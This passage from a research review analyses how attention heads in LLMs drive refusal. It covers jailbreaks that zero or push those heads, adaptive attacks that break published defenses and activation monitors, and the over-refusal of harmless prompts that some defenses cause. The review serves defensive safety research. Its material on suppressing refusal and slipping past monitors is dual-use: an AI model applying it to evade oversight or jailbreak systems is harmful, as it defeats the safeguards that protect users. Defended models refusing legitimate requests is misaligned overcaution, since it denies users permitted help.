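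Deng, Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026). They studied a jailbreak that places the opening words of a compliant answer after the end of the user's turn, so that the model treats them as its own. They picked the ten heads that seemed most involved and set each one's output to zero. They called a head a safety head if attack success rose and a continuation head if it fell, on the theory that a continuation head drives the model to continue whatever text it has been given. The table shows attack success in Llama-2-7b-chat when they zeroed heads together.

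| Test set | None zeroed | One safety head | Three safety heads | Three continuation heads | Three random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 20.8% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

The safety heads clearly matter more than random ones, but the model still resisted two thirds of the AdvBench attacks with all three safety heads removed. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) zeroed up to 20 heads that attend strongly to the system prompt in each of three models, and each model lost at most one refusal. They attribute this to compensation by the rest of the network but did not test that explanation.

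Zhou and colleagues raised attack success from 0.04 to 0.64 by flattening the attention of a single head. Huang and colleagues zeroed about 50 heads in Llama-3 before it answered a poisoning request.

### Different rules select different heads

Five groups have searched for important heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and found them in different layers. The head with the largest effect was in the second layer in Zhou and colleagues' search and in layer 4 in Arai and colleagues'. Most of Yin and colleagues' suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3. Huang and colleagues' top heads are in layers 12 and 16, and Deng and colleagues' are mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. Part of the disagreement comes from where each group looked. Yin and colleagues, for example, examined only layers 0 to 14.

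The rest comes largely from the selection rules. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, show how two rules can look for different things in the same model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model. To find "detection heads", they measured how much more attention the last token gives to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement:

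$$D=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(A_t(x_{\text{harm}})-A_t(x_{\text{neut}})\big)\right].$$

Here $T$ is the set of positions where the prompts differ and $A_t$ is the attention share of token $t$. A head that gives "bomb" 30% of its attention and "model" 10% scores 0.2. The score identifies heads that respond to harmful words, but it doesn't measure what those heads output. To find "refusal heads", the researchers measured how far each head's output points along a refusal direction while the model writes its reply.

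Attention to the system prompt is a less direct criterion still, because a safety-trained model refuses most plainly harmful requests without a system prompt.

Selecting heads by the effect of disabling them seems the most direct rule, provided the effect measured is on refusal. Zhou and colleagues' score measures any change in the model's output. *SafeSeek* (2026) restates the score as a drop in the probability of refusing, which would be a better measure of safety but is not the original formula.

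Deng and colleagues' first selection step has a problem too. They describe running the model on a prompt it refuses, replacing one head's activation with its value from the jailbreak, and computing

$$\Delta=D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{refused}}\,\|\,P_{\text{jailbreak}})-D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{refused}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}}).$$

If a head does nothing, replacing its activation leaves the output unchanged, so the second term is zero and $\Delta$ takes its highest possible value. The score as described would therefore rank useless heads first. The score makes sense if activations from the refused prompt replace those in the jailbreak instead. The reported scores are small for most heads, which suggests that the code does this.

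The second step selects safety heads because zeroing them raised attack success on the three test sets, and the table then reports the effect of zeroing them on the same test sets. Some of the increase could be luck in picking the best of ten. The random heads weren't picked for their effect, so their results don't have this bias. Choosing the safety heads on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half would remove it.

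The data used for selection can also change the result. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) repeated four published searches for "safety regions" with ten sets of harmful prompts. These searches look for weights, neurons or layers, not heads. The researchers could not reproduce the layer search. For the others, they measured overlap as the number of components in all ten selections divided by the number in at least one. The overlap for neurons was 0.48 to 0.62, but it fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 after they removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

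Requiring all ten selections to include a component is strict. If each selection had a 95% chance of including a given component, all ten would include it only 60% of the time. An overlap of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a fairly stable core, but an overlap of 0.14 is hard to explain this way.

### Zeroing a head is not the same as pushing it

Suppose a model refuses when its components' contributions along the refusal direction add up to at least 2. Eight selected heads contribute 0.25 each and everything else contributes 3, for a total of 5. Zeroing the eight heads leaves 3, so the model still refuses. Subtracting 0.5 from each head's contribution instead makes it −0.25, which lowers the total to 1, so the model complies. Zeroing therefore shows that the model can refuse without these heads, while subtracting shows that they can control refusal by overriding everything else.

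Yin and colleagues rightly conclude that suppressing these heads is enough to produce a jailbreak, but not that real attacks must work this way. Attack templates do have a similar effect on these heads, lowering their scores below the level seen on harmless prompts.

The random-head comparison in that experiment may not be entirely fair. The size of the push depends on the length of $r_v$, which the tracing formula doesn't make equal across heads, so the suppressed heads may have received larger pushes than the random ones. The suppressed heads are also concentrated in the earliest layers, where a change can affect the most later computation. The description of the random heads gives their number but not their layers. These differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 95% to 4%, but applying pushes of equal size to random heads in the same layers would show how much they contribute.

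The strength of the intervention also matters in Deng and colleagues' work. Zeroing three continuation heads lowered attack success on AdvBench from 16.0% to 11.2%, while multiplying their output by five raised it to 64.2%. Multiplying by five adds four times the heads' normal output, so it is four times as large a change to that output as zeroing.

The two studies also start from different prompts. Yin and colleagues used plain requests that the model nearly always refuses, so attack success started near zero. Deng and colleagues began with a jailbreak that already worked 16% of the time on AdvBench. Its success rate rose to 34%, but that doesn't show whether the model would start answering plain requests.

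### Redundancy and compensation

A head may contribute to refusal without being necessary for it, because other components supply enough of the same signal. Chu and colleagues tested this in six models by swapping the detection heads' output between harmful and neutral prompts, then measuring the effect on the refusal heads. Giving the detection heads their neutral output on a harmful prompt removed 19.5–34.6% of the refusal heads' difference between the two kinds of prompt in five models. Giving them their harmful output on a neutral prompt produced 39.4–70.6% of that difference.

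Redundancy would produce this asymmetry. If a refusal head responds fully to a harm signal from either of two sources, removing one source changes nothing, but adding one to a neutral prompt produces the full response. The detection heads seem to be one of several such sources.

Llama-3-8B was the exception. Removing the detection heads' harmful output accounted for only 0.7% of the difference, and adding it to neutral prompts accounted for 18.2%. Pushing eight early heads in the same model led to 95% attack success. These results don't conflict, because the heads and interventions differ, but they show that we can infer little about one set of "safety heads" from a finding about another.

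Compensation is a further possibility. Later components receive a different input when an earlier head is missing, and they may write more toward refusal in response. If head $h$ contributes $c_h$ to the refusal direction, removing it changes the total by

$$\Delta R=-c_h+\sum_{k}\Delta c_k,$$

where the sum covers the later components. Suppose a head contributes 2 and the later components respond by adding 1.5. The total drops by only 0.5, and the head looks four times less important than it was. A researcher could detect this by running the test again with the later components fixed at their original outputs. The total would then drop by 2.

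Simple redundancy and compensation both leave the refusal intact, but only compensation makes later components write more toward refusal. The removal results above don't distinguish between the two. Measurements by Chu and colleagues provide some evidence against compensation by the later refusal heads, which wrote less toward refusal when they zeroed the detection heads. Zeroing random components had little effect. But the MLPs or other heads could still have compensated.

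The MLPs probably matter a good deal. Zeroing the "safety neurons" that Chu and colleagues found in the MLPs reduced the refusal heads' contribution more than zeroing the detection heads did. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found a role for MLPs, mostly in late layers and when the model refuses because it lacks the knowledge to answer. For those refusals, removing selected heads usually weakened the signal more than removing random heads did. Yin and colleagues did not test MLPs.

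### What a random-head control can show

Heads can also push against refusal, as the continuation heads do. In the separate study of reasoning models, Yin and colleagues found that suppressing 3% of the heads that work against refusal was enough to bring harmful outputs below 10%.

These opposing heads can make comparisons with random heads misleading. Suppose a model has 100 heads of equal strength, 60 contributing +1 toward refusal and 40 contributing −1, for a total of 20. Removing ten random heads lowers the total by only 2 on average, because they include about six positive heads and four negative ones. Removing ten positive heads lowers it by 10. If those ten are the selected heads, they look five times as important as random ones, even though all the heads are equally strong.

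A small effect from random heads therefore shows that the selection found heads working in the same direction, without proving that refusal is concentrated. To test for concentration, an experimenter should compare the top-ranked heads with random heads that also write toward refusal.

*Attributing and Exploiting Safety Vectors through Global Optimization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that refusal is spread more broadly across heads. Zeroing heads and replacing their outputs identified largely different heads in four models, and refusal broke down completely only when about 30% of all heads were changed.

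### Whether the defenses need special heads

A defense can work even if its designers are wrong about which heads cause refusal. In DETAM's transfer test on Llama-3-8B, for example, using the selected heads cut attack success from 96% to 4%, while using random heads cut it to 22%, about 80% of the same reduction.

Li and colleagues call the choice of heads critical, based on a similar comparison in Llama-2. The choice does help, since more than five times as many attacks succeeded with random heads as with the selected ones. But the transfer test has only one figure for random heads, with no range over repeated draws. Most of the benefit also came from boosting attention to the request in almost any heads.

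Deng and colleagues' defense depends much more on the choice. At every token, it runs the model three times: normally, with the safety heads amplified threefold, and with the continuation heads amplified threefold. It then combines the three sets of logits:

$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}}-z_{\text{cont}}).$$

A token becomes more likely if amplifying the safety heads favors it more than amplifying the continuation heads does. The table shows attack success with the selected heads and with random ones.

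| Model and test set | No defense | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 26% | 11% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B, MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 10% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, JailbreakBench | 36% | 9% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaliciousInstruct | 68% | 7% | 67% |

Random heads were almost useless here, probably because this defense gets its push toward refusal from the heads themselves. Amplifying two random groups and subtracting one result from the other gives a difference with no particular connection to refusal. In DETAM, by contrast, the boost itself directs the model toward the harmful request, whichever heads are boosted.

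The same distinction helps explain why AttentionSwitch and ASGuard blocked about as many attacks regardless of which heads were chosen. In both methods, the push toward refusal comes from training, so it can work through many different heads.

Deng and colleagues also found that their safety heads serve different functions in different models. They asked each model whether AdvBench requests were harmful. Zeroing the safety heads in Llama-2 cut the share it recognized as harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%, while Qwen2.5 recognized 97.1% with or without its safety heads. The Llama-2 heads apparently help the model recognize harm, while the Qwen2.5 heads seem to matter only for acting on that recognition. Transferring a defense between model families by matching their "safety heads" could therefore reinforce the wrong function.

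A successful defense doesn't show that its heads normally cause refusal, either, because amplifying a head can create an effect that it barely has at its usual strength. Chu and colleagues doubled the output of the top 3% of detection heads in Llama-3-8B, and the share of safe replies under GCG rose from 72% to 97%. Yet removing those heads' harmful output in that model had accounted for only 0.7% of the difference in the refusal heads.

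### How many components the detector reads

The settings of Yin and colleagues' training-free detector show how widely the harm signal is spread. The table gives the number of candidate components in each model and the number of top scores, $m$, that the detector averages at its best setting.

| Model | Candidates | Scores averaged | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 295 | 115 | 39% |
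| Gemma-2-9B | 635 | 577 | 91% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 952 | 38 | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 722 | 151 | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,055 | 875 | 83% |
| Qwen-7B | 569 | 456 | 80% |
| Qwen-14B | 749 | 347 | 46% |

The figure for Llama-3-8B can't refer to heads alone, because the model has only 1,024 of them. It may include MLPs, which are part of the paper's opening analysis, although the detector's formulas cover only heads. Counting one MLP per layer would bring the total to 1,056, so all but one component would have passed the test. That is hard to believe, because only 118 of the 416 heads in the first 13 layers passed a looser version of the test, though that version used the traced directions instead of the mid-layer one.

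This count is more clearly wrong for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, each with 8 heads and one MLP. That makes 234 components, fewer than the 295 candidates. The detector must also read something else, such as the residual stream or the same component at several token positions. The published description doesn't specify which, so it can't be used to work out how many of the 875 scores come from heads.

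In Llama-3-8B, the scores of hundreds of components must rise together for the detector to flag a prompt. It flags one when the average of the 875 scores exceeds 1.262 standard deviations. If the 17 persistent heads each scored 10 and the other components averaged zero, the overall average would be only 0.19.

Yin and colleagues write that $m$ is typically much smaller than the candidate set, but in three of the seven models it is at least 80% of the set. The table reports only the best value, so a smaller $m$ might have worked nearly as well in those models. Gemma-2-27B did best with 38 scores, so a concentrated monitor is possible in at least one model. For the other models, this detector supports the claim that harm signals survive jailbreaks much more than it supports monitoring a few special heads.

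### A comparison that could settle the dispute

A fair test would apply all the selection rules to the same models and prompts. Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B are natural choices because many existing results come from them. The experimenters would select heads by attention, by output along the refusal direction, by probe accuracy and by the effect of removing them. They would then disable the same number of heads from each list and test the model on a separate set of prompts that includes both plain requests and jailbreaks.

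Each list would need its own random controls, drawn many times from heads in the same layers that write toward refusal about as often. The experimenters would zero the heads in one run and apply pushes of equal size in another. They would also measure compensation by recording what the later components write, and check that the replies remain coherent.

If the selected heads outperform these controls under both zeroing and pushing, refusal depends on them, and shielding or repairing them makes sense. If they outperform the controls only when pushed, they are useful places to intervene, but most of the refusal mechanism lies elsewhere and would stay exposed if only these heads were protected. If matched random heads do about as well in both tests, a defense can use whichever heads are most convenient. The same controls should then be run on the defenses themselves, since DETAM's results show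 that a method can keep most of its benefit without the heads it was designed around.

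## How the defenses hold up when the attacker knows about them

Most attack results so far come from jailbreaks designed to defeat a model's refusal, without knowledge of the defense being tested. A defense in public use will also face attackers who know how it works. How much that knowledge helps them depends on what they can see and change.

### Four kinds of attacker

Song and colleagues assume the weakest kind of attacker for AISA, a user who sees only the model's replies and doesn't know what defense is running. This user may have plenty of computing power and develop prompts on other models, but can't see inside the target model, change its weights or edit its system prompt. They think most such users write their own prompts or copy them from online forums.

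A user who knows about a defense has the same access as one who doesn't, and the defense still runs. But this user can look for prompts that defeat both the defense and the model's refusal.

An attacker who has the weights is in a much stronger position. Monitors, AISA's steering and changes to attention are extra code that runs alongside the model, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Head dropout and ASGuard change the weights, so they survive a download, but the attacker can still suppress heads, delete the refusal direction or fine-tune the model again. If a company hosts a public model with a monitor, an attacker can also download the same model and practice on it before attacking the hosted service.

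A fine-tuning customer can change the weights only through the provider's training service, and the provider still runs the finished model and can keep a monitor on it. Training may shift the activations that the monitor reads, but there is little evidence on how much this matters. Song and colleagues also tested AISA outside their threat model, on models that other people had fine-tuned on illicit material or stripped of refusal, and they report consistent detection. They seem to have trained new probes for each version, so the result suggests that a provider can retrain the probes after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether the old probes would keep working.

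| Attacker | Monitors and AISA | Sharpening and DETAM | Head dropout and ASGuard | Protection during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who sees only replies | Active | Active | Active | Not relevant |
| User who knows the defense | Active, but a target | Active, but a target | Active, but a target | Not relevant |
| Someone with the weights | Attacker can switch them off | Attacker can switch them off | Active until the attacker alters the weights | Attacker can leave it out |
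| Fine-tuning customer | Active, but may need retraining | Active | Effect of further training unknown | Active |

### What makes a test adaptive

In an adaptive test, the attacker changes strategy to counter the defense's design and spends considerable resources doing so, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They follow a long-standing rule in computer security by assuming that the attacker knows how the system works, so the result reflects the strength of the defense rather than the attacker's ignorance.

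They criticize two common shortcuts in testing defenses. Some researchers use a fixed collection of old jailbreaks. Others run a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense, often with little compute.

To see why old jailbreaks are a poor test of a monitor, note that an attack has to get a harmful answer without triggering a flag:

$$P(\text{attack works})=P(\text{harmful answer})\times P(\text{no flag}\mid\text{harmful answer}).$$

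The people who wrote the recorded jailbreaks were only trying to get a harmful answer. They had no reason to avoid a monitor that didn't exist yet, so its miss rate on their prompts shows how often an attack escapes it by accident.

An attacker who can keep trying can get past a monitor that rarely fails. If a monitor misses 3% of an attacker's prompts at random, the chance that it misses at least one of $n$ prompts is $1-0.97^n$, which is 46% for 20 prompts and 95% for 100. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt would probably need fewer prompts.

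Surviving an adaptive test doesn't prove that a defense is secure, because a better attack may exist. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defenses by hand and to release them in a form that others can easily try to break.

### What the published tests cover

Yin and colleagues say their training-free detector has "strong adversarial robustness". They base this claim on the three collections of recorded attacks in its benchmark, which don't show what happens when an attacker also tries to suppress the harm signal. Some attacks, such as CodeAttack, weaken that signal even though their designers weren't trying to evade a monitor.

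The detector averages hundreds of scores in most models, so disrupting a few heads might not be enough to fool it. But a prompt that lowers some of the scores could easily lower many of them, because they all measure the same refusal direction and later components build on what earlier ones write.

AISA was tested only against attackers who don't know about the probes, which matches its threat model. Song and colleagues did check whether the probes' accuracy depends on which model an attack was made for, using a mixture of jailbreaks and harmless instructions. Probes on Llama-2-7B were 98.3% accurate when the attacks targeted that model and 91.2% accurate when they targeted Mistral-7B. Probes on Mistral-7B were 98.3% accurate when the attacks targeted their own model and 96.9% accurate when they targeted the other. Targeting the monitored model evidently didn't make an attack harder to detect,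 but these attacks were aimed at the model's refusal rather than at the probes.

AISA's attack set contains no optimized suffixes, which is odd because the example jailbreak in the paper's description of its threat model ends in gibberish that looks like one.

The obvious way to attack DETAM is to mislead the language model that locates the harmful request. None of the five attacks in DETAM's main test was designed to do this, so their low success rates are weak evidence of how DETAM would hold up against an attacker who knows it depends on finding the right words.

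Head dropout should be easier to test fairly because the defense is in the weights, so an attack optimized against the retrained model automatically takes it into account. The near-zero attack success rates that Huang and colleagues report would be much stronger evidence for the defense if they optimized their attacks against the retrained model, but it is unclear from their paper whether they did.

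ASGuard's main test uses past-tense requests, but an attacker who knows about the repair has no reason to use only those. In Llama, the repair also worked against GCG and, less fully, against LogiBreak.

Of the fine-tuning protections, the repair by Lee and colleagues was the closest to being tested adaptively. It failed when they spread a harmful update over more directions than it deletes.

### The adaptive test of attention sharpening

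Hu, Chen and Ho tested sharpening against an attacker who knows about it by running GCG on models with sharpening switched on, so that the search could find suffixes that work despite the defense. They otherwise used the same set-up as in their study of how attention falls during an attack.

Averaged over the four models, the attack succeeded 42% of the time without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of $T=0.4$, and 23% at $T=0.2$. Lower temperatures mean stronger sharpening. In Qwen2.5-7B, success fell from 63% without sharpening to 11% at $T=0.2$, while in Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 11% to 9%. Qwen accounts for about two thirds of the average improvement at $T=0.2$. Average success across the other three models fell only from about 35% to 27%.

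The search ran for 2,000 steps with a 60-token suffix, well above the 500 steps and 20 tokens that Nasr and colleagues give as typical for GCG. It also had access to the defended model, which made it a much better test than replaying old suffixes.

But Hu, Chen and Ho describe no change to the attack's objective. GCG normally looks for a suffix that makes the model start its reply by agreeing, which doesn't specifically target the way sharpening redistributes attention. Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. The 23% is therefore best read as a minimum for what a capable attacker could achieve.

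Sharpening could also make GCG itself work less well. GCG uses gradients to decide which tokens to try, and a sharper softmax can make those gradients smaller. If all the attention falls on the prompt, a token's share $\alpha_i'$ responds to a small change in its own score $s_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_i'}{\partial s_i}=\frac{\alpha_i'(1-\alpha_i')}{T}.$$

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token's share changes with its score at a rate of 0.22 without sharpening, 0.19 at $T=0.4$ and only 0.03 at $T=0.2$. At $T=0.2$, the share is already so close to 1 that small changes in the score hardly affect it.

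Some of the drop at $T=0.2$ could therefore come from a search with less information to guide it, rather than a model that is harder to jailbreak. This effect may be limited, because GCG also runs the model on its candidate suffixes before choosing one. Repeating the test with an attack that doesn't use gradients would help settle the question.

### Twelve published defenses, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses using gradients, automated search, reinforcement learning that trains a language model to write better attacks, and a competition with over 500 human participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

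Many of the 12 defenses are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. The table shows some results for automated attacks.

| Defense | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to redirect harmful activations | 100% |
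| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text before the model acts on it | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text before the model acts on it | 71% |

The new attacks often had much higher success rates than the old ones. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for a standard set of injection attacks, while the new attacks succeeded 96% of the time. On a selected group of tasks and defenses, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

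None of the 12 defenses monitors or reinforces selected attention heads, so these results can't show that head-based defenses would fail. Circuit Breakers is the most similar, because it also changes how a model processes harmful requests internally, and it failed completely. Head dropout and DETAM have near-zero attack success rates on standard attacks, but so did most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, so such rates are weak evidence that a defense will withstand an attacker who knows about it.

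The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can be fooled. Manual checks would also matter for head-based defenses, since many of their published results rely on keyword matching.

### Activation monitors in real services

Kramár and colleagues, who worked on probes for Gemini at Google, write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their findings nevertheless informed probes that Google has deployed.

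Their results also show how much rewording a prompt can matter. The probe they selected missed 2.4% of harmful cybersecurity prompts disguised with existing jailbreaks, but 42.5% of those that a language model had newly rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text instead of the activations, missed 8.7% of the first set and 20.7% of the second. The researchers call the rewritten set "adaptive red teaming", but the rewriting model made one attempt at each prompt and got no feedback from the probe. The probe's miss rate rose almost 18-fold even though the attack wasn't adaptive by Nasr and colleagues' definition. Another probe missed 3.9% of the rewritten prompts, the fewest of any probe, but it also flagged a large share of harmless prompts.

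*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested its own activation probes against attackers who knew about them. The probes detected anywhere from none to all of the attempts, depending on the model and the attack.

The results for Beam look better. Alfano and colleagues turned on their probe and replayed attacks that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had made on the model. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, so the probe flagged about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The attackers had adapted to Beam, but they couldn't adapt to the probe because their attacks were only replayed against it.

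Two other details may make the 0.56% look better than it should. Alfano and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply, but a service that shows replies as the model writes them might already have revealed something harmful by then. Gray Swan also supplied some of the material behind the probe's training data, so the replayed attacks may resemble examples the probe learned from.

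### The defenders' reply

These tests often give the attacker more access than a real user would have. A user of a hosted model can't read its activations, compute its gradients or see a monitor's score. When Nasr and colleagues tested text detectors, they fed each detector's confidence score back to the automated attack, which a sensible provider would not reveal to users.

Keeping a defense secret helps, but perhaps not by much. One of the 12 defenses, MELON, detects injected instructions by running the model a second time with a different prompt. An automated attack with no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95%. Human participants also broke every defense they faced, even with limited information about the system.

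A provider can also combine several defenses. If the Gemini probe and Flash made independent mistakes, only about 9% of the rewritten prompts would get past both ($0.425\times0.207$), but a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other. Google's design also limits the use of Flash by sending it only the prompts that the probe is uncertain about, so Flash can't correct the probe when it is confidently wrong.

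Nasr and colleagues found that combining detectors did not stop their attacks, but they still consider detectors useful against less sophisticated attackers. The strongest results on the *AI Security Leaderboard* are credited to layered safeguards, which suggests that layers can also help against more sophisticated attackers when a developer invests in them for long enough.

The best argument for an imperfect monitor is that it makes attacks take more effort. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored effort because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all. If every attempt on Beam succeeded at the average rate from the replay, an attacker would need about 12 attempts per success without the probe and about 179 with it.

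Those attempts also expose the attacker. Each one has a 0.56% chance of succeeding unnoticed and at least a 7.71% chance of raising a flag. If the provider suspends an account at its first flag, the attacker's chance of an unnoticed success before suspension is at most $0.56/(0.56 + 7.71)$, or about 7%.

Real services can't be quite so strict, because they would suspend innocent users after false alarms. Attackers can also open new accounts, and once someone finds a prompt that works, others can use it without repeating the search. Better tools also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. The automated attacker that Alfano and colleagues built to generate training data achieved half of 100 harmful goals on Beam when allowed 30 queries per goal, while PAIR needed 131. With 256 queries, it achieved 84%. The automated attacker had some advantages over an ordinary user, such as being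 able to return to an earlier point in the conversation.

All of these replies depend on a provider that controls access to the model. They do not protect models with published weights, including most of those in the attention-head studies, once an attacker runs a private copy.

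## What the defenses cost ordinary users

Most people never try to jailbreak a language model, but a defense that runs on every prompt affects them too. It may make the model refuse harmless requests or give worse answers, or make the service slower and more expensive. Each of the usual tests measures only some of these effects.

### What the tests measure and what they miss

Knowledge benchmarks are used to test whether a defense damages general ability. MMLU has about 14,000 general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K has math problems. Few of these questions look harmful, so a model could refuse every question about picking locks and still get its usual score.

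Instruction-following tests check requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum length. The strict score counts a requirement as met only if the reply satisfies it literally, while the loose score allows small formatting differences. Neither score measures whether the content is useful.

Preference tests come closer to what users notice. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's replies to 805 requests with a reference model's, and the win rate is the share the model wins. Hu, Chen and Ho used GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the reference. A modern model's replies can get noticeably worse and still beat those of such an old model.

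Over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest has 250 of these, OKTest has 300, and OR-Bench-Hard has over 1,000 that safety systems often refuse. Because these prompts are deliberately difficult, a 60% refusal rate on them doesn't mean models would refuse 60% of users' ordinary requests. The tests count only refusals, so a vague or unhelpful answer passes.

Refusal rates on the same test can differ a lot between studies. On OR-Bench-Hard, undefended Llama-2-7b-chat refused 92.3% of prompts in Li and colleagues' study and 79.1% in Huang and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues used Meta's default system prompt, which stresses safety and may explain some of the gap. The 13-point gap is larger than the effect of either group's defense on this test, so only comparisons within a study are reliable.

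### Refusals of harmless prompts

The table shows the share of harmless prompts that models refused before and after two of the defenses, DETAM and head dropout, were applied. DETAM increases attention to the part of the prompt it identifies as the user's real request, and head dropout retrains the model with random attention heads disabled.

| Defense | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
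| DETAM | Llama-2-7B | XSTest | 32.0% | 66.4% |
| DETAM | Llama-2-7B | OR-Bench-Hard | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Head dropout | Llama-2-7B | OR-Bench-Hard | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Head dropout | Llama-3-8B | OR-Bench-Hard | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| Head dropout | Qwen-7B | OR-Bench-Hard | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Head dropout | Qwen2-7B | OR-Bench-Hard | 14.5% | 13.3% |

DETAM more than doubled false refusals on XSTest, from 80 prompts to 166. Li and colleagues still present the results as an advantage because two other defenses did worse. SafeDecoding refused 77.6% of XSTest and 99.5% of OR-Bench-Hard, while PAT, which adds an optimized protective text to the prompt, refused 78.0% and 94.5%.

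DETAM's refusals may have risen on one test and fallen on the other because of how it locates the request. That step has a language model complete a sentence beginning "The hidden intention is to", which presupposes a hidden intention even when the user is being open. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, the stated goal probably includes "kill", and DETAM then multiplies attention to that word. When the alarming words are incidental to the goal, the boost would draw attention away from them. Comparing the located goals on the two tests would help check this explanation. Refusals also had little room to rise on OR-Bench-Hard, since the model already refused nearly everything.

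Head dropout changed the refusal rate on harmless prompts by less than three points in every model, and the rate fell slightly in three of the four. Qwen2-7B refused the fewest of these prompts, but it also remained the most vulnerable to jailbreaks after training. A low refusal rate can reflect a less cautious model, so it is hard to interpret without the attack results.

ASGuard, which repairs a known weakness in selected heads, caused far less over-refusal than the same repair applied to random heads.

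Yin and colleagues tested their training-free detector on OR-Bench-Hard with Llama-3-8B. It cleared 41.8% of the harmless prompts, while the model itself answered 32.9%. Two other training-free methods, GradientCuff and the conditional steering method, cleared 5.3% and 29.0%.

The detector's advantage over the model doesn't reduce refusals for users. If a service blocks every prompt the detector flags, users get an answer only when the detector clears the prompt and the model doesn't refuse it. The share answered therefore can't exceed the model's own 32.9%. It would be only about 14% ($0.418\times0.329$) if the two made mistakes independently. The real figure is probably between these, because both tend to react to the same alarming words.

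AISA, which uses 16 head probes to steer replies toward refusal, lets a provider choose how cautious to be. Song and colleagues compared several settings on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the average harmfulness of replies to their own collection of attacks, where 1 is safest and 5 is worst.

| Setting | False refusals, XSTest (of 250) | False refusals, OKTest (of 300) | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
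| Refuse above 0.5, no steering | 23 | 88 | 1.24 |
| Steer above 0.15, refuse from 0.85 | 47 | 95 | 1.12 |
| Steer above 0.4, refuse from 0.85 | 14 | 62 | 1.30 |

Lowering the steering threshold from 0.4 to 0.15 more than tripled false refusals on XSTest and improved safety modestly. The uncensored version of the model showed the same pattern, and its false refusals rose from 6 to 31. Song and colleagues chose the 0.4 threshold and describe the results on harmless prompts as nearly identical to those of the undefended model.

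The OKTest counts are hard to reconcile with AISA's detection results. On the instruct version of this model, AISA classified 99% of OKTest correctly, so it flagged only about three of the 300 prompts. If the detector used the usual cutoff of 0.5, refusing every prompt that scored above it should have added at most about three refusals to the model's own. But that setting produced 26 more refusals than the chosen setting. The two experiments may have used different probes or cutoffs, so the exact OKTest counts are somewhat uncertain.

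### Effects on ordinary answers

AISA changed no score by more than 0.03 points across four knowledge benchmarks and two models. For example, the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.44 on MMLU and 82.79 on GSM8K both with and without AISA. This is expected, because AISA does nothing when the risk score is 0.4 or lower, and exam questions rarely score higher. But these results don't measure how good the replies are when a harmless prompt falls in the steering range.

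DETAM acts on every prompt, and its effect on ordinary users is easier to see. The share of prompts for which Llama-2 met every requirement fell from 29.4% to 26.6% on the strict score and from 39.0% to 33.8% on the loose one. The larger loss on the loose score suggests that the problem is more than small formatting slips. If DETAM identifies the goal as "write a poem about autumn", a requirement to use exactly twelve lines may fall outside it and receive less attention. The effect is probably small, because the boost lasts only for the first five tokens of the reply. Li and colleagues report these tests only for Llama-2 but acknowledge that changing more heads harms a model's writing, particularly in models with little safety training, such as Vicuna.

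Attention sharpening, which concentrates every head's attention on its highest-scoring tokens, lowered the average AlpacaEval win rate across four models from 83.2% to 80.7%. The drop was 1.4 points in Mistral-7B and between 2.5 and 3.2 points in the other three. With 805 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the drop in any one model could be chance, but a drop in all four is stronger evidence of a real effect.

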